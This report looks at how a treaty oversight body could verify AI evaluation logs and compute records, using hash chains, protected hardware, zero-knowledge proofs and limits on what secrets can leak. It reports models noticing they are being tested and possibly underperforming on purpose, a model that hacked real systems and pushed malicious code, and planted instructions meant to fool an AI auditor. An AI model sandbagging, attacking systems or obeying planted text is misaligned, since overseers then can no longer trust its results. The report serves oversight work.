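The record below, for the model from the example site, is invented. Suppose the treaty requires tighter security for any model that succeeds on at least half of its attempts at these hacking tasks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the final parameters in the compute log; 16-bit format; served by the operator |
| Safeguards | On; no attempt to bypass them |
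| Tasks | 400 private tasks, version 2.1.0: 4 for exploration, 296 for tuning, 100 for the final test |
| System prompt | Version 7, identified by its hash |
| Tools | Command line and code editor, in an isolated environment |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; medium reasoning effort |
| Attempts and budget | 5 attempts per task, with up to 1 million tokens each |
| Elicitation | 12 prompts tried over three days; no extra training |
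| **Score** | **150 of 500 attempts succeeded (30%)** |
| 95% confidence interval | 23–37%, allowing for repeated attempts at the same tasks |
| Tasks solved at least once | 46 of 100 |
| How the other 350 attempts ended | 120 refusals, 130 at the token limit, 100 wrong answers |
| Grader | Language model, identified by version and prompt; wrongly fails 20% of successes and passes 5% of failures |
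| Other final runs | One, cancelled after 40 tasks because of a server fault; partial log kept |
| Signs of test awareness | The model voiced suspicion in 210 of 500 transcripts |
| Transcripts | 500 from the model and 500 from the grader, identified by their hashes |
| Tester | The operator's own staff |

The model at first appears to be well below the limit. The top of the confidence interval is 37%, and correcting for the grader's errors raises the score to only 33%. A summary with the score and the interval would support that conclusion.

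The other fields support a different conclusion. In 250 of the 350 unsuccessful attempts, a refusal or the token limit stopped the model before it gave an answer. If all of those attempts would have succeeded under other conditions, the score would have been 80%. The model succeeded in 60% of the other 250 attempts, which ran to the end, but that figure is probably too high for the whole set because harder tasks are more likely to use up the token budget. The oversight body can conclude only that the model's ability lies between 30% and 80%, a range that includes the capability limit. It should ask for another test with the safeguards off and a much larger token budget.

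If the log had shown that the safeguards were off and that all 350 failed attempts had ended in wrong answers before reaching the token limit, the score would still have been 30%, but the first reading would have been right.

The transcripts are much more sensitive than the other entries, and inspectors would have to read them under stricter controls.

### When the model suspects a test

A complete log shows how a model behaved in a test, but some models can tell that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can distort results. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model may deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. In a test of propensity, it may act more honestly or cooperatively than it would in ordinary use.

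UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the technical results behind that report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

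If a model raises the possibility that it is being tested in 96% of runs, a test of 1,000 runs would include only about 40 in which it does not. If the model behaved well in all 1,000 and awareness of the test made no difference to its behavior, the oversight body could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If only the 40 count, the body could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. Even those 40 may not be reliable, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

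Anthropic tried to measure how often the released Mythos 5.2 acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it, using tools that read a model's internal state. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An oversight body would need the size and direction of this effect most, since a model that always suspects a test but never changes its behaviour poses no problem for testing.

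The sample record shows how hard the effect is to isolate. Suppose the model succeeded in 50 of the 210 attempts in which it voiced suspicion (24%) and in 100 of the other 290 (34%). It may have held back when it suspected a test. But the harder tasks may also have looked more artificial, or longer attempts may have given the model more chances to mention its suspicion. To separate these explanations, a tester could run the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test.

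After the hacking incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement.

The Network asks testers to report any suspicion a model voices that it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. It warns that a model may suspect a test without saying so. An international log should also give separate results for attempts with and without voiced suspicion.

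Another response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI, whose newer models also detect many tests, recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. It also looks for misbehaviour outside formal tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by having AI agents search for it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Records of this monitoring would be valuable to an oversight body because they include behaviour during ordinary work, but they come from inside the company and are much harder to standardise than test results.

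Realistic evaluations also have limits. UK AISI tested whether three earlier Claude models would sabotage safety research and found no instances. It cautioned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

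An oversight body that followed this advice would count a logged attack against the model whether or not the model suspected a test. It would give less weight to a clean record, especially if the model had voiced suspicion in most of the transcripts.

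## Proving that a log is complete and belongs to the declared model

The sample evaluation log recorded a score of 30%, a hash identifying the model and one cancelled run. Before relying on the log, the oversight body would need evidence that its entries were true and that the operator had not edited it, left out other runs or tested a different model. A tool that provides evidence for one of these points may provide none for the others.

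| Property | Question for the oversight body | Main tool | What that tool can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Has anyone changed the record since the operator made it? | A hash or signature, lodged with another party at the time | A record that was false from the start |
| Complete | Are any records missing? | A chain of hashes, matched against an independent count of computation | Jobs too small to affect the count |
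| About the declared model | Did this model produce these results? | A signed report from protected hardware, or a cryptographic proof | Differences between the tested copy and the one in use |
| True | Did things happen as the record describes? | Reruns of random samples, and measurements from outside the chip | A false label on work that really took place |

A log can be unaltered, complete and about the right model, yet still be wrong. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests, the testers mistakenly believed that the models had no internet access. If the testers had signed a log with "no internet" in the settings field, the signature would have been valid even though the entry was false.

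### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table covers one day at the example site, which has 600,000 chip-hours available each day. The hashes are invented and have four characters instead of the typical 64.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, 480,000 chip-hours | None | 7c1e |
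| 2 | Serving users, 60,000 chip-hours | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Internal inference, 30,000 chip-hours | b204 | 93af |

At midnight the operator sends the final hash, 93af, to the oversight body. Suppose it later decides to tamper with the log.

- If it changes entry 2 to 90,000 chip-hours, that entry's hash becomes, say, e58d. Entry 3 still contains b204, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the break. The operator can repair entry 3 by inserting e58d, but this changes the final hash, which no longer matches 93af.
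- If it removes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a hash that belongs to no entry in the log.
- If it removes entry 3, the two remaining entries still fit together perfectly. Only the oversight body's copy of 93af reveals the loss.

The chain therefore protects the log only after the operator hands over the final hash. Before midnight, the operator can rewrite the whole day's log and recalculate every hash in a fraction of a second. Handing over a hash every minute would leave much less time for this and add almost no data, because a hash is only 32 bytes.

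An operator could also keep two chains and send a different final hash to each of two rival states. The states would detect this if they compared hashes. A *transparency log* makes the comparison routine. It is a shared register that lets people add entries but not delete them, so that every reader sees the same list.

To check one record out of a million in a chain, inspectors have to recalculate every hash from that record to the end. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. With about a million records, inspectors can confirm that a record belongs under the root using only that record and 20 other hashes, without seeing any of the other records.

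### Events that nobody logged

Suppose the operator also runs a job of 12,000 chip-hours that day and never enters it in the log. All the hashes still match. The chain can't reveal the missing job, because it links only the entries that the operator chose to write.

An independent count of computation can narrow this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the declared jobs are reproducible and that their computation adds up to the total that inspectors estimate from sensors such as power meters. The three entries add up to 570,000 of the day's 600,000 chip-hours, which implies that chips sat idle for the other 30,000. If the sensors indicate only 18,000 idle chip-hours, the operator has to explain the remaining 12,000, or 2% of the day's total.

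The oversight body can find only gaps larger than the error in its own count. Even with the strongest additional checks that Kimpson and colleagues considered, power readings could miss hidden work equal to 5.9% of a site's capacity, which is about three times the size of this job.

The operator could also fill the gap in the total by logging 12,000 chip-hours of customer service that never took place. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang warn that a developer that produces all of its own commitments can fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". They want an outside witness, such as a network tap, to hash the traffic between servers.

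Rerunning random samples would also help detect invented jobs. To pass a rerun, an invented job needs outputs that the declared model generates, and generating them takes about as much computation as doing the job honestly. Copying outputs from earlier jobs would take less computation, so inspectors should also search for duplicates.

Evaluation runs are too small for this kind of accounting to detect. The sample evaluation allowed 500 attempts of up to a million tokens each. For a model with 500 billion parameters, that takes at most about 350 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 0.06% of the site's daily capacity. An operator could run the test five times, delete the four highest scores and leave no noticeable gap in the accounts.

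The remedy is to register each run before it starts. The operator would send the oversight body a commitment to the model, the tasks and the settings, and receive a run number. The operator would then have to account for every number, including those of crashed runs. An unregistered practice run could still go undetected if the operator had the tasks, which is a good reason for someone else to keep them.

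### Running the test inside protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test in which the auditor keeps the tasks and the developer keeps the model. The team, from the University of Cambridge, uses a trusted execution environment to bring the two together:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the dataset.
2. The protected environment starts from published software and creates a new pair of keys. It attests to the software and to the public key.
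3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted so that only the environment can read them.
4. The environment hashes the model, the test code and the dataset. It then runs the test in an isolated space, so that hostile code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the measurements.
5. It signs a statement containing the hashes and the overall score, and the statement goes into a transparency log.

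The signed statement ties the score to one exact set of parameters and one exact test. The operator never sees the questions, so it can't train on them. It also can't secretly repeat the test until it gets a convenient score, because the auditor has to upload the test for every run.

The same design could later show users that they are talking to the tested model. The environment would load a model only if its hash matched the published statement, and would sign each reply together with the prompt and the model's test score.

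Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's protected virtual machines. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The machines had no GPU, which made the prototype slow and expensive.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
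| 4 processor cores without protection | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without protection | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The protected test cost 2.2 times as much as an unprotected test on an ordinary processor and 48 times as much as a test on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, one protected environment would take more than eight years to generate the 500 million tokens that the sample evaluation allowed.

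Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to have as little as fivefold overhead, and Asad and Grunseid have since measured losses of 1 to 3% for protected inference with well-chosen settings. A model with 500 billion parameters would still need several GPUs, and the oversight body would have to verify how the owner had connected them, which is an unsolved problem.

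The lower scores in the table are partly due to compression. To fit the model into the protected environment, the team stored its parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, and the compressed copy did worse on the general-knowledge test. Differences in how much text each setup could handle also contributed. The design includes a signed statement that a compressed copy came from a particular full model, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. A treaty should require the operator to test the version it uses, especially since compression could bring a model below a capability limit.

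The parties also have to trust the company that made the protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' products, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. An American and a Chinese system could then each certify the same result. But both systems would hold the model and the test, so a flaw in either could leak them.

Their signed statement contains only an overall score. For an international log, the environment should also sign hashes of the settings and transcripts, so that inspectors could later examine the settings and transcripts and confirm that they belonged to that run.

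### Proving which model answered

A state that trusts no foreign chip maker would want evidence that doesn't depend on hardware. One option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it would show that the parameters behind a published commitment produced a given answer to a given prompt.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying A by B gives C:

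- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Once the operator has committed to C, the checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by these numbers gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by that result gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, as it should. If the operator had changed the 50 in C to 51, the second number would have been 145.

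This check saves no work on matrices of two rows, but the saving grows quickly with size. A full proof chains many such checks together and draws its random numbers from a range large enough that a false result almost never passes. The numbers come from hashing the operator's own commitments, so nobody has to ask questions live. The proof also masks the values to keep the model's parameters secret.

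*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies these ideas to a DeepSeek model. Multiplying a matrix of *a* rows and *n* columns by one of *n* rows and *b* columns takes *anb* multiplications on a chip. In the paper's method, the number of conditions to prove grows only with *an* + *nb*, which is about 930 times smaller than *anb* for 1,024 tokens and a parameter matrix of 10,000 by 10,000. But proving one condition takes far more computation than one multiplication on a chip, so proofs still require a lot of computation overall.

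The most advanced published system is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source code on 2 November 2026. Anthropic staff built it with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as one possible use. Razzaq (2026) writes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a regulator could use it to confirm that chips were doing inference, or that a company was serving only approved models.

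Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 17 billion. The cost of a proof depends on this smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

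| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, or 21 seconds on a single thread |

According to Anthropic, proving a model's output with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The comparison is with standard software serving the same model on eight H100s, and the ratio was about 72 across the runs and 94 at the heaviest load. FlashProve is still a large advance, since the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

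The example site uses the equivalent of 2,500 chips to serve users, and proving all of their output would take at least 180,000 more, which is impractical. The site could instead prove a random sample, because FlashProve can produce its proofs after the model has answered. At the measured speed, one H100 could produce 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. As with network records, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% were false.

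The more serious restriction is length, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while each attempt in the sample evaluation could run to a million. It could generate a proof for a short answer to a factual question, but not for an agent's attempt to break into a computer. A start-up called Attestable announced a similar product in August 2026. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, reports that the company describes its speed measurements as early results and that the product can handle 16,000 tokens. That is still less than a fiftieth of a million-token attempt.

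FlashProve also needs more checking before governments could rely on it. Claude helped build it, and because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that a computer can verify. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the verified protocol and the running code) and that Anthropic does not promise they match. Constantin quotes the company calling the work "intermediate progress".

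A proof covers only the parameters the operator committed to. Anthropic measured FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Maverick, and an operator that served customers an 8-bit version would need a separate commitment. The oversight body would also have to check the commitment against the final parameters in the compute log. Otherwise an operator could commit to a weak model, give valid proofs of its answers and leave a stronger model undeclared.

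Zero-knowledge proofs compete with two other ways of tying an output to a model.

| Method | Extra computation per answer checked | What the oversight body has to trust | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | 1–3% at best | The chip makers | The owner can attack the chips physically |
| Rerun in a secure facility | About one more run | The equipment in the facility | The operator has to bring its model there |
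| Zero-knowledge proof | 70–95 times in FlashProve | The mathematics and the checking software | The limit on length |

The last method is attractive for a treaty, despite the computation it requires, because rival states could each write their own checking software. For now, reruns seem the better choice for long evaluations, and proofs could serve for short samples from models that an operator refuses to bring to any facility. Methods that need less computation may change this. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that repurposes techniques for keeping users' data private as a check on which model answered.

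### Proofs for training

Proving how an operator trained a model is much harder than proving that the model gave an answer. A large training run has about a million steps, each adjusting all the parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the first system to prove steps of a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model. The system took about 250 seconds to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a whole run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

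Rounding causes another problem. Most proof systems use exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results as they go, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference, but it is not acceptable for training, where the purpose is to establish which calculation the chips performed.

Their proposal, from June 2026, would prove randomly chosen steps instead of the whole run:

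1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes that fix the model's design, the dataset and the starting parameters.
2. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every step and add the hashes to a chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes its contents, and only then reveals which steps it will check.
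4. The operator repeats the chosen steps from stored parameters. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the declared design, data and parameters lead to the hashes in the chain and to the traffic that the taps recorded.

The operator could also prove throughout the run that its total computation remained below a legal threshold. It would not have to reveal the model's design.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Most of that pays for making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has yet built the system. The researchers think a working demonstration is possible in about 36 months, around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips.

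The design depends on storing old parameters, which at the example site would limit when the auditor could ask questions. If each training step used 16 million tokens, the run would have 1.25 million steps and complete one about every six seconds. The operator could easily store the last 100 sets of parameters, which would take 100 terabytes at a terabyte each, but they would cover only ten minutes of training. Storing every set would take 1.25 million terabytes. To let the auditor check older steps, the operator would have to save occasional copies, record every setting needed to replay the training exactly, and replay it from the nearest earlier copy.

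The proposal also leaves out much of how developers train leading models today, including mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres. The taps cannot capture traffic between chips inside a server. One common way of dividing a model among chips loses 64 to 89% of its communication speed when engineers make it exactly repeatable, so it would need new software. The paper lists 13 open problems in all. The paper presents the missing cases as extensions of the same design, which may prove right, but an oversight body should not plan on having proofs of training this decade.

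### Formats for signed records

All of these methods produce signed statements, and inspectors from different countries will need software that can read them. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose the most relevant format in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft they submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

 Their format covers one kind of statement, a record of what an AI agent did during a session.

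Each record holds a list of timestamped entries. An entry can be a user's message, the model's reply, a step in its reasoning, a call to a tool, the tool's result or a system event. Links between entries let a reader reconstruct the order of events, and a signature covers the whole record. The format also works with transparency logs and with attestation, so a protected machine could provide evidence of which software made the recording.

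These fields would suit the transcripts in an evaluation log. For the other parts, an oversight body would have to add its own fields, which the format allows. The most important of these would be the hash of the model's parameters.

The draft is at an early stage. The first version is from February 2026 and was due to expire on 29 August, because the IETF treats such documents as works in progress that last at most six months. The draft also defines numeric timestamps inconsistently, in seconds in one passage and in milliseconds in another. This would matter in an investigation, because software that mistook seconds for milliseconds would date a 2026 record to January 1970.

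In 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a broader standard on how organisations should manage AI systems. It calls for event logs, but Birkholz and colleagues do not match any of its requirements to their signed record. ISO and IEC have also worked on a separate standard for AI system logging.

Existing rules were written for domestic regulators and require records to be kept for a fairly short time. Birkholz and colleagues cite a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and recommend at least 12 months for logs in their own format. A treaty would need to require longer retention, because developers can resume training from old saved models. Signatures and hashes can show that an old record is genuine only if the operator still has it.

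## Who may see sensitive contents

The longer an operator keeps its records, the more there is to steal. The example site's full log would hold training code, customers' conversations and the results of every dangerous test. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state has to reveal something to show that it is complying but may believe that doing so makes it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

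### What the records could expose

| Contents | Where they appear | Who could exploit them |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Saved copies of the model | Anyone who wants the model without paying to train it, or wants to remove its safeguards |
| Training methods | Code, datasets and settings in R&D entries | Rival developers and their governments |
| Customers' conversations | Inference transcripts | Customers' competitors, blackmailers and foreign police |
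| Military and intelligence use | Account names, transcripts and times of heavy use | Opposing armed forces |
| Unpublished test questions | Evaluation logs | The operator, which could train its model on them |
| Dangerous outputs | Transcripts of weapons and hacking tests | People who want to build a weapon or attack a computer system |

These secrets belong to different people, so the operator's consent to disclosure is not enough. Customers have a claim to the privacy of their conversations, and an outside tester has to hide its questions from the operator. A working recipe for a pathogen should stay secret even if every party to the treaty would agree to share it.

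Metadata can reveal a lot even without these contents. Suppose the example site's 20,000-chip training job ends on 1 March, and internal inference then rises from 5% to 30% of the site's computation while staff test the new model. A rival that saw the daily percentages could guess that a release was a few weeks away. If a defence ministry's account suddenly became busy at night, an opponent might suspect a coming operation. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) warn in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that even combined reports of how people use a system can reveal sensitive patterns.

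### Four levels of access

ISED advises testers to match the detail they share to the audience. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. A treaty could apply the same idea to every field in its logs:

- All parties receive totals.
- Cleared analysts at the oversight body see metadata about individual jobs.
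- Transcripts, code and test questions stay inside a secure evaluation environment, which releases only an agreed answer.
- Nobody releases the weights. The operator loads them into the environment for a check, and they never leave it as an answer.

| Field | All parties | Cleared analysts | Secure environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Total for each type of work | Figure for each job | – |
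| Site and chips | Number of chips | Chip identifiers and dates of use | – |
| Time window | Reporting period | Start and end of each job | – |
| User | – | A code number | Name and account |
| Model | Whether it is on the approved list | Hash of the parameters | The weights |
| Data | – | Token counts and hashes of datasets | Code and datasets |
| Transcript | – | Hash | Full text |
| Links between jobs, and whether outputs feed into training | – | Yes | – |
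| Evaluation | Whether the model passed | Score, uncertainty, settings and tester | Questions and transcripts |

The code number lets an analyst see that one customer is behind 200 small jobs without learning who the customer is. The operator should choose the number at random instead of hashing the customer's name, because an analyst could guess the name behind a hash. To detect a training run split between cloud companies, all of them would need to use the same number for the same customer, which would also make that customer easier to identify.

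Evaluators can test a model thoroughly while its weights stay secret. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any procedure on a model without copying its weights. They want outside evaluators to be able to do more than the usual sending of prompts and reading of answers, because a model's internal workings can reveal dangerous abilities that its answers do not.

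The analysts are a weak point. Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats includes an evaluator who stores a password carelessly, a contractor with a grudge, and state spies. They recommend giving each person only the access their role requires, training staff to handle confidential material, and using non-disclosure agreements with clear penalties, as long as the agreements do not weaken whistleblower protections. Such an agreement does little to prevent a leak ordered by the analyst's own government. Operators should therefore assume that a rival may eventually see the job-level metadata, and the treaty should require that any data they could not tolerate leaking be kept in the secure environment.

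### One request from question to answer

Suppose the oversight body wants to check the 2.7 million chip-hours that the example site's operator logged as internal inference. It picks 300 records at random and asks whether the declared model produced all of them. The steps below follow Cankaya's design but add advance agreement on each question and a final wipe.

1. **Agree on the question.** Both sides approve its wording, the program that will answer it and the possible answers, in this case yes or no.
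2. **Send the request.** The oversight body sends the hashes of the 300 records over a one-way optical link. The sending device has a laser and no receiver, and the receiving device has no laser. The operator monitors the link to confirm that nothing travels back.
3. **Admit the records.** The operator supplies the matching records and the settings needed to rerun them. Optical splitters send identical copies to three separate computers. The operator trusts one of these, the oversight body trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different supply chains.
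4. **Check the commitments.** Each computer hashes the records. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the operator has failed the check.
5. **Rerun the work.** A small, simple computer gives the recorded inputs to a fast AI chip and compares the results with the recorded outputs. The fast chip can be one that nobody trusts. It never sees the recorded output, so it cannot pass the comparison by copying that output.
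6. **Compare the answers.** If the three computers disagree, no answer leaves the environment and the parties investigate.
7. **Release the answer.** The operator's equipment converts the optical signal to an electrical one and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. It also controls the timing. Both sides receive a copy, and the oversight body's computer checks that the operator has not changed the answer.
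8. **Destroy the working copies.** The parties wipe the computers' memory, and could use the method that Amodo Design tested to confirm that nothing remains. The original records stay in the operator's own storage.

If the answer is no, Cankaya would let the environment release the hashes of the suspicious records so that inspectors would know which ones to ask about. A rerun could also fail because the operator gave the wrong settings or the equipment was faulty.

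Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. A system called CIVET analysed radiation readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a pass or fail, because the readings could reveal a weapon's design. Cankaya reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI check needs far more computing power, so Cankaya uses three computers so that each side needs to trust only its own.

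The oversight body's computer reads the operator's secrets, so the operator still has to be sure that it can send data out only through the monitored fibre. The oversight body also has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the computer, which sits in a building the operator owns. Both sides rely on the splitters and one-way links, which either can take to a laboratory for testing.

Cankaya sets a stricter standard for the evaluation environment than for the rest of the site. A hidden channel of a few hundred bits per second may be too slow to matter in a hall full of AI chips, but a leak of a few bits from the evaluation environment could be serious. The environment may need only three racks, which would make it easier to guard.

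Proposals differ on where those racks should be. Cankaya prefers an environment inside each monitored facility, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. But each new environment is another place that could leak. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, possibly on neutral ground. This would concentrate guards and expertise in one place, but operators would have to send their secrets there.

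### Questions that need judgement

A rerun can show which model produced a text, but not whether a project was really safety research. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes giving such questions to an AI auditor that reads the private files inside a trusted execution environment. The auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error, and a simple filter blocks anything else. Its explanation goes into an encrypted report that only the files' owner can open, for use in a later dispute. The auditor keeps no memory between sessions.

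Rowstron tested the idea on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. The auditor checked five properties, such as whether the code implemented the system described in the paper. It distinguished code that matched the paper from code that belonged to a different paper.

A cheating operator could hide an instruction in its files telling the AI auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron's design does not prevent this, but it preserves a signed hash of everything the auditor read, so an investigator could later prove that the planted text was there. Cankaya's three computers would not solve the problem if they all ran the same AI model, because the same text could fool all three. If they ran different models, the models would often disagree on difficult cases even without tampering, and this would block the answer. For now, the environment should give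 final answers only to questions that a calculation can settle, and use the AI auditor to choose records for closer study.

The prototype also has an option that sends material to a commercial AI company's model for better analysis. A treaty would have to forbid this, because the company would see some of the secrets. Another version keeps everything inside the protected machine but uses smaller models. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes OpenMined's related work on commercial audits, which aims to let auditors check a model without the developer having to share it.

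### How narrow questions can extract a secret

A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a series of them can reveal almost anything. Suppose a rival knows that a model has between 1 billion and 1,024 billion parameters. It asks whether the number is above 512 billion, then above the midpoint of whichever half remains, and so on. Ten questions would find the number to the nearest billion. Nine would identify the day of a release planned for the coming year, and 256 would extract a 256-bit encryption key.

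Rowstron's remedy is to limit the number of questions. The most that a session can reveal is:

bits revealed ≤ number of questions × log₂(number of possible answers)

A session of 40 questions, each with four possible answers, can leak at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so extracting it would take at least 100 billion sessions.

The limit protects short secrets much less well. Nineteen yes-or-no questions, fewer than half of those allowed, are enough to learn both the parameter count and the release date. Four sessions could reveal 320 bits, more than an encryption key. A treaty should therefore set a yearly budget as well as one for each session, and both sides should reject questions unrelated to a rule.

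A budget like this need not weaken the checks, because one answer can cover many records. The yes-or-no question about the example site covered 300 records with a single bit. If the environment instead reported how many of the 300 had failed, there would be 301 possible answers, which could reveal up to 8.2 bits. Asked once a fortnight, the question could reveal about 214 bits a year if answered with a number, compared with 26 bits if answered yes or no. It makes sense to ask for a yes or no first and request the number only when a record has failed.

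The timing of an answer can also leak information, so Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes. Faults are harder to deal with. The oversight body's computer could be programmed to give a wrong result, which would block the answer and so send a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and would have the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate. But which check fails also carries information, so if the parties tolerated one fault in every 100 checks, the computer could send almost 7 bits.

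### Simpler protections and what they cost

A secure environment would be expensive. The parties could use simpler methods for less sensitive material, but each of these hides something an inspector might need.

| Method | What it protects | What evidence it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction (removing names or passages) | The people and secrets in those passages | Anything the removed passages would have shown |
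| Aggregation (releasing only totals) | Individual jobs and customers | Links between jobs, and single suspicious jobs |
| Delayed release | Release dates and short-lived technical leads | None if the operator committed to the record at the time, but inspectors may learn of a violation too late to act |
| On-site reading, without copies | Contents that someone could otherwise copy in bulk | The chance to search the material at scale or have others recheck it |
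| Two-party approval | All contents, against a rogue official or a one-sided search for secrets | Whatever a refused request would have found |

**Redaction** changes the record, so its hash no longer matches the one the operator committed to. The operator can avoid this by adding a random number to each field, hashing the fields separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. It can then reveal a job's time and chip type but withhold the user's name, and inspectors can still check the revealed fields against the tree's original root. Because the operator chooses what to remove, someone should check a sample of the redactions inside the secure environment.

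**Aggregation** works well for a threshold on large runs and badly for almost anything smaller. For example, a hidden job of 12,000 chip-hours is 0.02% of the example site's total for the period. Anthropic uses a related method, Clio, to study how people use its Claude models. Software analyses the conversations and shows staff only general summaries. According to Cankaya, this has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not connect the results to automatic enforcement.

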